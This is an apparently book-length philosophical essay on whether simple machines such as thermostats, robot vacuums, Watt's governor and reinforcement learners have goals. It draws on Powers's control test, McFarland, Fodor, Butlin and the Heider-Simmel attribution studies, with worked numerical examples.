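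The thermostat is both plastic and persistent. The room reaches 20°C from a cold start or a warm one (provided that it is colder outside), and if someone opens a window the heater runs for longer. The small Roomba with only Cruise and Escape is plastic with respect to covering the floor, because it will do so from any starting point. It is also persistent when the disturbance is an obstacle, because Escape turns it round when a chair would otherwise end the job. But it doesn't change its behaviour to compensate when someone drops crumbs behind it. Calling a machine persistent therefore requires naming the disturbance as well as the outcome.

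A more demanding version of the idea goes back to the psychologist William James. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, retells James's comparison between Romeo and iron filings. The filings move to a magnet much as Romeo moves to Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall to reach Juliet. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, while the path can change without limit.

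Marken uses this comparison against the 1943 paper, saying that it counted all goal-oriented behaviour as purposeful. This is slightly unfair, because the paper's narrower class of teleological behaviour requires error correction, which the filings lack. The comparison is a stronger objection to the idea that simple machines have goals. When the lamp is behind a glass door, Braitenberg's vehicle pushes against the glass as the filings push against the card. In the open, it changes its path to follow a moving lamp, so it falls between the filings and Romeo, though closer to the filings.

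### A ball in a bowl

A ball placed anywhere in a round bowl ends up at the bottom, and it returns there if nudged. The ball seems both plastic and persistent, as Tugby states those two marks, yet hardly anyone wants to say that its goal is to reach the bottom.

Lee and McShea explain in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* how Nagel excluded the ball from goal-directed systems. For Nagel, goal-directedness comes from how a system is organised inside. When a deviation changes some of its parts, other parts must respond to that change in a way that corrects the deviation. If the target ship moves, its sound reaches the torpedo at a different angle, and several parts of the torpedo then act together to turn the rudder. The ball has no parts that respond in this way.

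Nagel also required that the parts be able to vary independently. Suppose that the ball weighs 1 newton (about 100 grams) and that the bowl curves like part of a sphere 20 cm in radius. Near the bottom, the pull back towards the centre is roughly

weight × displacement / radius,

so 2 cm from the centre it is 1 × 2/20 = 0.1 newtons. Given the bowl and gravity, the displacement fixes the pull, and nobody can have one without the other. In a thermostat, a cold sensor and a running heater are separate facts. Cut the wire between them and the sensor will be cold while the heater stays off. The same goes for the light sensors and wheels of Braitenberg's vehicle.

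The source of the ball's energy is a second reason to exclude it, and the same reason excluded the towed torpedo. Whoever moves the ball up the side supplies the energy that brings it down again, while the heater uses its own supply.

I see no sharp line in nature that forces us to accept either requirement, and someone could insist that the ball has a very primitive goal. Still, independence is a sensible requirement because it marks the difference between a result that follows from one law and one that someone could prevent by cutting a wire.

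### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The control theorist William T. Powers proposed an experiment for finding out which of the many things a system affects it is actually keeping steady. It has four steps:

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, in a way whose effects are easy to calculate.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
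4. Compare the prediction with what happens.

If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, something is opposing the disturbance. The experimenter still has to check that the system's own action is opposing it and that this action depends on sensing the variable.

If a room loses 0.1 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, a heater running constantly at 1 kW keeps it 10 degrees warmer than outdoors, because at that point the room loses heat as fast as it gains it. If the outdoor temperature then falls from 10°C to 0°C and nothing opposes this disturbance, the room should also cool by 10 degrees, from 20°C to 10°C.

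Now the room has a 3 kW heater with a thermostat set to 20°C. When it is 10°C outside, the room needs 1 kW on average, so the heater is on a third of the time. When it is 0°C outside, the room needs 2 kW, so the heater is on two thirds of the time. The room's temperature stays near 20°C instead of falling by the predicted 10 degrees, so this first test supports the guess that the thermostat controls the temperature.

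At −15°C outside, holding the room at 20°C would take 35 × 0.1 = 3.5 kW, which is more than the heater can supply. The heater runs all the time, and the room settles at 15°C, 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature. That is still 20 degrees warmer than the −5°C that the constant 1 kW would have given, but the thermostat no longer controls the temperature. It loses control below about −10°C outside, and also in hot weather, because a heater can't cool a room.

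The arithmetic is easier to see with a heater whose power varies smoothly. Suppose it supplies 5 kW for each degree by which the room is below 20°C. Two equations then hold at the same time:

power = 5 × (20 − room temperature)

room temperature = outdoor temperature + 10 × power

Solving them together, as Marken does for control systems in general, gives

room temperature = (1000 + outdoor temperature) / 51.

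At 10°C outside the room is at 19.8°C, and at 0°C outside it is at 19.6°C. A 10-degree disturbance moves the room by 0.2 degrees. (The 3 kW limit still applies, so the formula fails in very cold weather.)

Meanwhile the power rises by almost exactly 0.1 kW for each degree the outdoor temperature falls, although the thermostat has no outdoor thermometer. Someone who plotted the power against the outdoor temperature could easily conclude that the cold outside was acting directly on the thermostat. Cziko's *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* opens with Powers's claim that the life sciences have made this mistake about animals by treating behaviour as a simple chain from cause to effect with the organism in the middle.

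### The sensor and the room

A second disturbance shows that the guess about the room was wrong. Suppose a small lamp next to the thermostat keeps its sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The lamp barely heats the room itself, so if nothing else changed, the room would stay at 20°C and the sensor would rise to 25°C. Instead, the heater stays off until the room has cooled to 15°C and the sensor is back at 20°C. So the test shows that the thermostat corrects the temperature at its sensor, as one would expect from the living room with the roaring fire.

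Marken thinks that living things also control what they perceive. For example, a pilot keeps the cockpit readings where she wants them, and this also controls the aeroplane's actual attitude if the instruments are accurate.

This test answers part of Taylor's question about which result is the goal. The thermostat also keeps the pipes from freezing, but if someone chills the pipes without chilling the sensor, the heater won't respond. Protecting the pipes is therefore a side effect, and we can tell this without knowing what the owner wants.

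If a goal is the state that a system corrects towards, a thermostat's goal may be a particular bend in a piece of metal. In many older thermostats, the sensor is a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. Wedging something against the strip makes the heater switch at the wrong temperature, but the strip still returns to the same bend. A defender of the view can accept that this bend is the goal, but it is very different from what people mean when they say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm.

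A thermostat corrects the temperature only as part of a loop that includes the heater, the air and the walls, so the goal does not seem to be in the thermostat alone. On a workbench, disconnected from the heater, the thermostat is a switch that turns on when its sensor is cold and off when the sensor is warm. If an experimenter holds the sensor at a given temperature, the thermostat cannot change that temperature.

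### What a Roomba controls

In 2009, members of an online forum argued about whether a Roomba's purpose is to clean rooms. One of them owned a model with a dirt sensor. When it detected an unusually dirty patch, the robot kept working there until the heavy dirt was gone, so he concluded that removing heavy dirt was one of the robot's own purposes. But the robot could not sense whether the whole room was clean, and it stopped when its battery ran out or he switched it off. A clean room was therefore his purpose and the designers', but not the robot's. He said that finding a machine's own purposes requires examining its inner workings or carrying out Powers's test.

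To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that each pass of the brush picks up 70% of the dirt on a patch, and that the robot repeats passes until one picks up less than 5 grams. If someone spills 100 grams of sand, the robot makes four passes and leaves about 0.8 grams. If someone spills 300 grams, it makes five passes and leaves about 0.7 grams, so tripling the sand barely changes the result. A robot that has no sensor and always makes one pass would leave 30 grams in the first case and 90 in the second.

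The sensorless robot would make the same pass over a clean patch, so its action doesn't depend on the dirt. It removes most of the sand, which looks like strong opposition to the disturbance when compared with having no robot at all. The fair prediction, however, is the amount of sand its ordinary routine would leave behind, and it leaves exactly that amount. Likewise, a steady sideways push of 0.1 newtons moves the ball in the bowl 2 cm and holds it there, just as we would predict from the bowl's shape.

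To test the room as a whole, the experimenter could scatter extra dust too thinly for the sensor to detect. The robot would run no longer than usual and would leave more dust behind. The forum member thought a better Roomba could pass even this test. It would need a more sensitive detector, and it would have to combine the time since it last found dirt with its method of covering the floor to keep going until the whole room was clean.

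His opponent thought this was hair-splitting. He argued that the designers wanted the Roomba to clean floors and it does, so that is its goal, whether or not it can tell when a room is clean. It is reasonable to use "goal" for a designer's purpose that the machine fulfils, but the owner was asking what the robot itself corrects. If the loop includes the owner, though, the owner and robot together control how clean the room is, even if the robot alone doesn't.

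### Goals that never arrive

The theory works best when the system reaches its goal. In a 1959 paper and a 1963 book, the philosopher Israel Scheffler asked how it applies when the system fails. In his example, a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. If being directed to a goal means receiving signals from it, the cat has no goal, because there is no mouse to send them. The same problem arises for Braitenberg's vehicle in a dark room.

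Dropping the requirement that the goal be present, or that the system ever reach it, leads to Scheffler's second difficulty, as Tugby explains. A cat's crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse or a bird. If the cat catches neither, its behaviour doesn't determine which one was its goal. Saying that the cat *intends* to catch a mouse would settle the question, but the theory was meant to explain purposes without relying on intentions.

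Feedback can itself cause failure. Suppose a machine that steers towards a light turns, at each step, by 2.5 times its error. An error of 10 degrees to one side becomes 15 degrees to the other, then 22.5 degrees back on the first side, and the machine never settles on the light. With a factor of 0.5, the error would shrink from 10 degrees to 5 to 2.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure and compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their lips. The machine has a goal under the 1943 definition because the error controls it at every step, but a theory based only on past successes can't assign it one.

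The usual fix is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, and if someone had lit a lamp, the vehicle would have driven towards it. With a bigger heater, the thermostat would have held 20°C even at −15°C. This method gives sensible answers for simple machines, because we can work out from their wiring what they would do. It may not distinguish between the cat's possible goals, since the cat would probably have chased a bird as well.

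Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this repair either have counterexamples or become empty. A simple counterexample would be a heater that is always on low, with a technician beside it who will fit a thermostat as soon as the room gets cold. The heater would correct the temperature if the room got cold, but it does not already have that goal. Requiring the system to stay as it is would exclude such cases, but then one must say which changes count, and "whatever would alter its goal" is circular.

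Philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen if someone struck the glass. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real disposition of certain systems, which no list of "would" statements fully captures. That may be true of cats, but assuming such a disposition seems unnecessary for a thermostat, since its circuit diagram is enough to explain everything it would do.

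### Direction from outside

In 2021, Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea kept persistence and plasticity as the marks of a goal-directed system but looked for their source in the system's surroundings. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) explains this "field theory" with the example of a beetle directed by polarised light. Older theories that placed the source of purpose outside the organism often traced it to a god whose intentions everything else served, but the field theory needs no intentions at any level.

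A lamp's light spreads through the whole room, so if someone knocks Braitenberg's vehicle off course, it is still in the light and can turn towards the lamp. This explains why the vehicle can recover from so many different positions, which a description of the wiring alone does not. The same explanation applies to the homing torpedo, which travels within the sound of its target.

But the uncrossed vehicle turns away from the same light, so the wiring must be at least as important as the field. The thermostat is also a problem for the theory, because its 20°C target comes from its setting and not from the air in the room. And the theory will have trouble excluding the ball in its bowl without some requirement like Nagel's about internal parts, since gravity surrounds the ball and brings it back from every side.

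Barandiaran and Rama set a much stricter standard in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They argue that genuine goal-directed behaviour has to begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or change strategy along the way, and end in a meaningful way, for instance because the system registers success or gives up for a reason. They also tie goals to the way a living system maintains itself, which would probably rule out all the machines discussed here.

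Their point about endings is useful even without that last condition. The thermostat switches its heater off because the sensor has reached 20.5°C. The Roomba with a dirt sensor leaves a patch because the sensor no longer detects dirt there, but it ends its run for reasons unrelated to the floor. The crossed vehicle has no way to finish.

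## Goals as internal representations

On a stricter view, a system has a goal only if it corrects towards some state and something inside it represents that state. This fits how people pursue goals. A woman walking to the station knows where she is going before she arrives, and if she had a different station in mind she would take a different road. The view is harder to apply to machines because people disagree about what makes part of a machine represent something.

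### McFarland's distinction

David McFarland, an Oxford zoologist who also wrote about robots, sorted systems by how they come to reach a goal. In the version that he and Tom Bösser gave in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots* (1993), the definitions amount to this:

- A *goal-achieving* system can recognise the goal on reaching it, or at least changes its behaviour then, but its surroundings largely determine how it gets there.
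- A *goal-seeking* system has a design that takes it towards the goal, although nothing in the system explicitly represents the goal.
- A *goal-directed* system contains an explicit representation of the goal, and this representation directs its behaviour.

McFarland's example of a goal-seeking system is a marble in a bowl, so his term "goal-seeking" is a very weak description. It also covers Braitenberg's crossed vehicle. Herbert is goal-achieving with respect to grasping cans, since its behaviour changes once it holds one. Allen's explore layer, which steers by a stored destination, is probably goal-directed. The first Roomba's behaviour doesn't change when the floor becomes clean, so with respect to a clean floor it is at most goal-seeking.

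In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, McFarland questions whether the study of animal behaviour needs the idea of goal-directedness at all. One of his reasons is that natural selection should favour animals that keep weighing the effort of a task against their other needs. Suppose a bird is collecting twigs for a nest, and each twig is further away than the last. A goal-directed bird, in McFarland's sense, carries on until the nest matches the one it represents, while a bird that weighs the effort will at some point stop to feed. But this argument counts only against animals that pursue a represented goal regardless of effort, because a system can represent a goal and still drop it when it takes too much effort.

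### What makes something a representation

Philosophers have no agreed account of representation, but they usually discuss some version of four conditions, which a car's fuel gauge can illustrate:

- It stands for something else. The needle's position stands for the amount of fuel in the tank.
- It can be wrong. A faulty gauge can show half a tank when there is none.
- The system uses it because of what it stands for. The driver stops for petrol because of the needle. The needle's shadow on the dashboard tracks the fuel just as well, but nothing depends on it.
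- It can persist when the thing is absent. The gauge fails here, since it shows only the present level. A note saying "half a tank on Friday" passes.

Many philosophers would drop the last condition, because seeing a cup seems to involve representing it even though the cup is right there.

These conditions suit representations of facts better than goals. For a goal, being unmet takes the place of being wrong. A shopping list, for example, isn't mistaken just because the cupboard is empty. Persisting when the thing represented is absent matters a great deal for goals, because a goal usually represents something that hasn't happened yet.

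The bend of the two-metal (bimetallic) strip in an old thermostat could stand for the temperature, but it is less clear whether the strip can be wrong. When a nearby lamp warms it, the strip could be misrepresenting the room's temperature or correctly representing its own. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan would settle this by asking what the strip's function is, which raises the question of where that function comes from. The strip is in the circuit because its bend tracks temperature, but that reason was the engineer's. The strip can't keep representing a past temperature, because it straightens when the room cools.

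The bend of the thermostat's strip varies with the present temperature, so a better candidate for the goal is the electrical contact that the strip touches. In a typical model with a dial, turning the dial up moves the contact so that the strip has to bend further before the heater goes off. The contact stays in place when the room cools to 17°C, and moving it changes the temperature at which the room settles. That is already quite close to a represented goal. An electric kettle has a similar strip that cuts the power when the water boils, but it has no dial, and only the strip's shape and metals determine when it switches.

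A digital thermostat stores the number 20, which stands for 20°C because the program compares it with a sensor reading in Celsius. If the sensor read in Fahrenheit, the same stored number would stand for about −7°C.

A number that stores the current target does the same job as the contact, so digital storage by itself matters less than one might expect. But a digital thermostat can also store targets that aren't in force, whereas a dial has only one position at a time. At three in the afternoon, a target of 20 degrees for seven that evening has no effect on the heater, yet it already represents how warm the room is to be at seven.

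### A vacuum that keeps a map

Later robot vacuums store far more than this. In *AI and the future of robot vacuum cleaners*, Touretzky (2021) points out that a robot that maps a room and uses the map to plan an efficient path is an example of representation and reasoning.

Manufacturers mostly keep their programs private, but a simple program of this type would divide the floor into square cells 5 cm across. A room of 4 by 5 metres has 80 × 100 = 8,000 cells. The program labels each cell as unknown, blocked, uncovered or covered. It picks the nearest uncovered cell, plans a route to it around the blocked ones, drives the robot there, and labels every cell that the brush passes over as covered. When no uncovered cell can be reached, it sends the robot back to the dock. Four labels need two bits per cell, so the map of this room takes up 2,000 bytes, about four times the working memory of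 the first Roomba.

The labels meet all four conditions. Each stands for the state of a patch of floor. A label can be wrong, for example when someone has moved a chair and the map still shows its legs. The robot uses the labels to choose its route, so it will detour around the place where the chair used to be. The labels also persist. Many current models return to the dock when the battery runs low, recharge, and then go back to the part of the floor they had not reached. While such a robot charges in the hall, its map still shows which half of the kitchen it has not covered.

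The map does not represent dirt, however. If the brush jams, the program keeps labelling cells as covered while the dust stays where it is. If this robot has a goal, it is to cover the floor, which its makers hope will clean it.

One could also object that the labels only describe how the floor is now, and that nothing stored represents how it should be. In the simple program, the goal is only implicit in the instruction to keep going until every reachable cell is covered. The objection doesn't apply to a slightly more complex robot that stores a list of rooms its owner has selected on a phone, such as the kitchen and the hall, and checks the map against it. The list represents an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and with a different list the robot would go to different rooms. So this robot has a represented goal at least as clearly as the digital thermostat does.

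### The dispute over Watt's governor

In the late 1780s James Watt fitted his steam engines with a governor to keep their speed steady. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each of which has a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve and closes it a little as they rise, so that the engine slows down again. Once the arms have settled, their angle θ from the vertical satisfies

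cos θ = *g* / (*l*Ω²),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s², *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 0.3 metres long, the angle is about 48 degrees at 7 radians per second and 59 degrees at 8.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor, which does not work in separate steps, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) to argue that a system can regulate itself well without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary governor that works like a computer program, repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating how far the valve should move, and moving it. The imaginary governor needs representations because it has to pass a measurement from one step to the next.

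Van Gelder rejected the obvious reply that the angle of the arms represents the speed. He argued that the equations for the arms and the engine already account for everything that happens, so the explanation doesn't need representation. The angle is correlated with the speed, but many things are correlated without one representing the other, and this correlation holds only when the engine is running steadily. If the load suddenly drops and the spindle jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second, the arms are for a moment still near 48 degrees, the angle for 7. He also thought representation was too crude a concept for the relation between the two, because the speed affects the angle at every instant and the angle affects the speed through the valve.

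William Bechtel answered him in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) by asking what the arms are for. The speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt needed something to carry information about the speed in a form that a valve linkage could use. The angle of the arms stands in for the speed, and the linkage uses it in that role.

This answers most of van Gelder's points. The shadow of the needle on the dashboard varies with the fuel level, but nothing uses it, whereas the linkage uses the arms. The moment of lag can count as a brief error, and the ability to be wrong is one of the usual marks of a representation. The two-way influence doesn't seem to matter either, since a driver's view of the road guides her steering while her steering changes the view. Van Gelder's point about explanation is harder to answer, because the equations are complete. But they would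 be equally complete if the device had come about by accident, and they don't specify what the arms are for.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a similarly permissive view in *Representation and the active consumer* (2020). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, even a simple transducer (a device that turns one physical quantity into another) can produce representations if the system uses them in the right way. The rival proposal he discusses requires perceptual constancy, such as the ability to see a plate as round from any angle. The governor and the thermostat lack perceptual constancy, so neither would have representations under that proposal.

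If Bechtel is right, the arms represent how fast the engine *is* going, so they correspond to the thermostat's bimetallic strip rather than its dial. To represent a goal, the governor would also need something that stands for how fast the engine *should* go. The basic device doesn't hold one exact speed, because a heavier load needs more steam, and the valve opens further only if the engine runs more slowly and the arms hang lower. If the linkage has an adjusting screw, the screw's position might stand for a desired speed, as the dial's does for a temperature. So the governor can represent its speed without representing a goal, and van Gelder and Bechtel mostly disagree about whether it represents its speed.

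### Fodor on paramecia

A permissive account of representation may apply to too many things. When a paramecium, a single-celled animal, bumps into something, it backs up and swims off in a new direction, much as a Roomba does. If the paramecium represents obstacles, it is hard to say why a thermostat shouldn't represent temperatures, and eventually why a paper clip shouldn't represent something too. Jerry Fodor, who held that human thinking consists of operations on mental representations, needed a way to exclude such cases, and he offered one in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986).

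Fodor divided the properties of things into those that figure in laws of nature, which he called nomic, and those that don't. Brightness and temperature are nomic, and a creature can respond to them just by having a part that they affect in a lawful way. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, because crumpled shirts come in many colours, fabrics and shapes, and no law governs how they affect light or eyes. Yet a person can recognise a crumpled shirt and respond to it as one. Fodor's explanation was that the person detects nomic properties, such as colours and edges, and infers from them that the object is a crumpled shirt. He held that this inference requires representations. We have no reason to attribute representations to a creature that responds only to nomic properties.

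The thermostat responds to temperature and the Roomba's bumper to force, so both fail Fodor's test for representations, as the paramecium does. Some newer vacuums may pass. iRobot's j7, from 2021, uses a camera to recognise and avoid power cords and pet waste, and being pet waste is not a property that appears in any law of physics. Fodor could reply that the software really responds to patterns of light and dark, which are nomic. But the same reply would apply to people, since everything a person sees also reaches her as patterns of light. If we may always redescribe a response to a shirt as a response to patterns of light, then nobody responds to shirts. If we may do so only when the creature isn't making inferences, then we have to know whether it has representations before we apply the test.

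Fodor's test is also an odd standard for goals. A room at 20°C is a nomic state of affairs, but a person can have it as a goal.

### A robot that stands cylinders upright

Christian List and Philip Pettit wrote *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that organisations such as companies and courts can be agents, and they began with something much simpler. Their robot moves around on a table that has cylinders on it. When it detects a cylinder lying on its side, it goes over and stands the cylinder upright. List and Pettit count it as a minimal agent because it has

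- representational states, which depict how things are around it;
- motivational states, which specify how things are to be;
- the capacity to process both, so that it acts when its surroundings don't match the specification.

Two different programs could produce this behaviour. One contains the rules "if you see something long and low, drive to it" and "if you are touching it, lift one end until it stops moving". The other measures the angle of each cylinder, compares it with a stored value of 90 degrees, and acts to reduce the difference. If someone changes the stored value to 0, the second robot lays cylinders on their sides, whereas the first would need new rules to do this. Only the second robot has anything that clearly specifies what orientation the cylinders should have. One could argue that the first robot's rules together amount to a motivational state, but Brooks could say the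 same of Herbert, which he built without explicit goals.

The digital thermostat also appears to meet the definition. Its reading depicts the current temperature, its stored number specifies the target temperature, and it acts when the two differ. The robot deals with many cylinders in many positions and has to combine driving with lifting, but this is a difference of degree. Anyone who accepts the robot as a minimal agent on these grounds should probably also accept the thermostat as an even more minimal one.

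### Whether goals must be separate from beliefs

In List and Pettit's definition, different states do the depicting and the specifying. As PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* explains, philosophers often draw this contrast by "direction of fit". A belief's function is to match the world, while a desire's function is to make the world match the desire. In a well-known example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if both lists have "butter" and the man took margarine, the detective corrects his list, whereas the man has to go back for butter.

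Some recent definitions of agency require both beliefs and desires. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose that even minimal agency needs action grounded in both, along with a model of the world that makes the action rational.

One simple test of whether a goal and a belief are separate is to try changing the goal while leaving the belief alone. A thermostat with a dial passes, since turning the dial changes the target temperature but not the bend of the strip. Braitenberg's vehicle is a harder case, because the signal in each wire both indicates how bright the light is and drives a wheel. Millikan calls states that do both jobs "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One of her examples is the honeybee's dance, which indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there.

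Crossing or uncrossing the vehicle's wires reverses its behaviour without changing what the sensors pick up, so one could argue that it does have separate parts, with the sensor readings as its beliefs and the wiring as its goal. But any machine with an input and an output, such as a doorbell, has some connection between them, so on this reading every such machine has beliefs and goals.

A more useful test is whether a machine can combine the same information with different goals and the same goal with different information. A mapping vacuum can use one map to clean the kitchen, clean the hall or find its dock, and its instruction to return to the dock works with the map of any house. Three instructions and four maps produce twelve patterns of behaviour from seven stored items. A machine that didn't store instructions and maps separately would need its own wiring for each pattern, which is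 why engineers build separate goals into flexible machines. By this test, the mapping vacuum is a better candidate for having goals than the thermostat, which can combine its targets with only one kind of fact.

A goal may not have to be separate from beliefs. Some philosophers think that even people have "besires", single states that work as both beliefs and desires. Recognising that a friend is in trouble might be one, if it moves a person to help without any further wish. If besires exist, that person would not count as pursuing a goal under a strict rule that goals must be separate from beliefs.

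### Butlin on learning from outcomes

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the difference between agents and simple controllers in how a system came to behave as it does. He starts from Dretske's theory of action, which can be illustrated by a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. The bird pecks at one, finds it palatable, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is now an action, governed by something like the thought that there are red pellets in front of the bird.

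A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heater, but it didn't learn the connection, so Dretske's theory excludes it. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin concedes that "otherwise thermostats would be agents" is an unsatisfying answer. He suggests that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew, but he grants Dretske the point without fully defending it, so his argument assumes that thermostats are excluded rather than showing that they are.

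Butlin argues that learning isn't sufficient for having goals. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each picture, the training procedure adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since it has internal patterns that correlate with pandas and learned to output "panda" because of them. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin thinks this is because its outputs don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of what that makes possible later.

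Systems trained by reinforcement learning can. They receive a numerical reward after each action, and the action also affects the situation they face next. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. After an action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(next) − *Q*(current),

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(next) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

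In a simple example, a learning vacuum can earn 2 points by cleaning a corner of the hall, or go through a doorway for no points and then earn 10 by cleaning a dirty kitchen. Either way, the run then ends. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. On the first trip through the doorway, the error for the doorway is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate stays at zero. Cleaning the kitchen then raises the kitchen's estimate from 0 to 5. On the second trip, the error for the doorway is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, while the corner's estimate can never exceed 2. The robot now prefers the doorway, which has never earned it a point, because it leads to the kitchen.

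Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*, and he proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process that has this sensitivity. He intends the same condition to identify which systems have goals. It excludes a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze, because that robot learned nothing. It also excludes a program that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation in which it pulls the next.

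The thermostat, the governor and the first Roomba all fail. The Roomba's running average of the distance between bumps changes what it does next, but feedback about results never changes its rules. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits from when she turned the dial would probably fail as well, since it would be learning to copy her settings, much as AlexNet learned to copy labels. The mapping vacuum is a harder case. Butlin says that planning with a model supplied by a programmer isn't enough for agency. This robot learns for itself where the walls are and where the doorways lead, and uses that to cover more floor, but it never learns that covering floor is worthwhile.

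This criterion does not depend on whether a system represents its goals. The learning vacuum stores numerical ratings of its options, none of which describes a clean kitchen. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report that Butlin, in a later paper, treats the goals of standard reinforcement learning systems as only implicit in their reward signals. A Q-learning system therefore passes his test without a represented goal, and a digital thermostat can fail it despite having one.

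Other accounts give representation a role. The abstract of *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies the essential property of an agent as the ability to model what *would* result from its actions. The mapping vacuum does this in a small way whenever it compares two routes, but the Q-learning vacuum doesn't. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) allows for several forms of agency but reserves "action for reasons" for systems that search ahead using a model of their surroundings.

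Butlin's test concerns a system's past, so two machines that now behave identically can differ in whether they have goals. Suppose an engineer records what the trained vacuum does in every situation and trains a second robot to reproduce it, as AlexNet was trained. Both robots go straight through the doorway to the dirty kitchen. Butlin accepts that only the first has a goal, because only the first robot's learning responded to what lay beyond the doorway. Someone who thinks that having a goal depends on what is now inside the machine will ask what the second robot lacks.

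## Describing a machine as if it had beliefs and desires

An intentional description ascribes beliefs and desires to a system. People can use one for almost anything, because it doesn't depend on how the system works or where it came from. For example, "it wants to get to the dirty kitchen" applies equally well to a robot vacuum that learned its route and to a copy trained to imitate it, and predictions based on it would be right for both.

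Three claims are easy to confuse: that people ascribe goals to simple machines, that doing so is useful to people, and that the machines really have those goals. Sailors may call the sea angry, and this may remind them to stay in port, but it doesn't follow that the sea is angry.

### How readily people do it

The best-known evidence comes from a silent film of about two and a half minutes, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures, and showed it twice to each of three groups of women undergraduates.

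They asked the first group, of 34 students, to write down what happened. Only one student used almost entirely geometric terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 students told a connected story.

The second group was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 viewers used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Half said that the triangles were two men fighting over a woman, the disc. These figures show how much viewers agree when they are looking for persons. The evidence that people see persons without being told to comes only from the first group's answers.

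The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered some of the same questions about persons. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the disc has come to kill a prisoner. The movements evidently affect which story people see, but viewers interpret even the original film differently. A writer in The Psychologist who has shown it to many audiences reports that some viewers take the large triangle for an abusive father and others for a harmless oaf whom the small shapes are harassing.

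According to *Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019), observers of the film "almost inevitably" see rational agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. The 1944 counts support a slightly weaker claim, since 15 of the 34 uninstructed students didn't tell a connected story. But the tendency is clearly strong, and it doesn't require a face or a body.

People treat robot vacuums similarly at home. Georgia Tech's *Humans Form Emotional Bonds with Robots* (2008) describes a survey of nearly 400 Roomba owners. Some gave the robot a name and a gender, dressed it in their school's colours or called it "my baby". NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, on research by Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University, mentions a woman who bumped into her Roomba and said "Excuse me". *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) reports that owners developed a kind of intimacy with the robot, which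 made cleaning more enjoyable.

Some of this could be due to the novelty of a new gadget. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave Roombas to 30 households and made 149 home visits over six months to see what happens after the novelty wears off. But they studied how people used the robot, which may reveal little about what people thought was going on inside it. Naming a robot or being polite to it is also weak evidence, because people name boats too and may say "Excuse me" out of habit.

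Jones remarks that observers credit the Roomba with plans it doesn't have. Such mistakes can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose an owner thinks the robot is heading back to a corner it missed. If she turns it round with her foot, she will expect it to try for the corner again, but a robot with only Cruise and Escape will drive off in the new direction.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that this way of talking was often correct if people used it carefully. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he calls ascribing a mental quality to a machine *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

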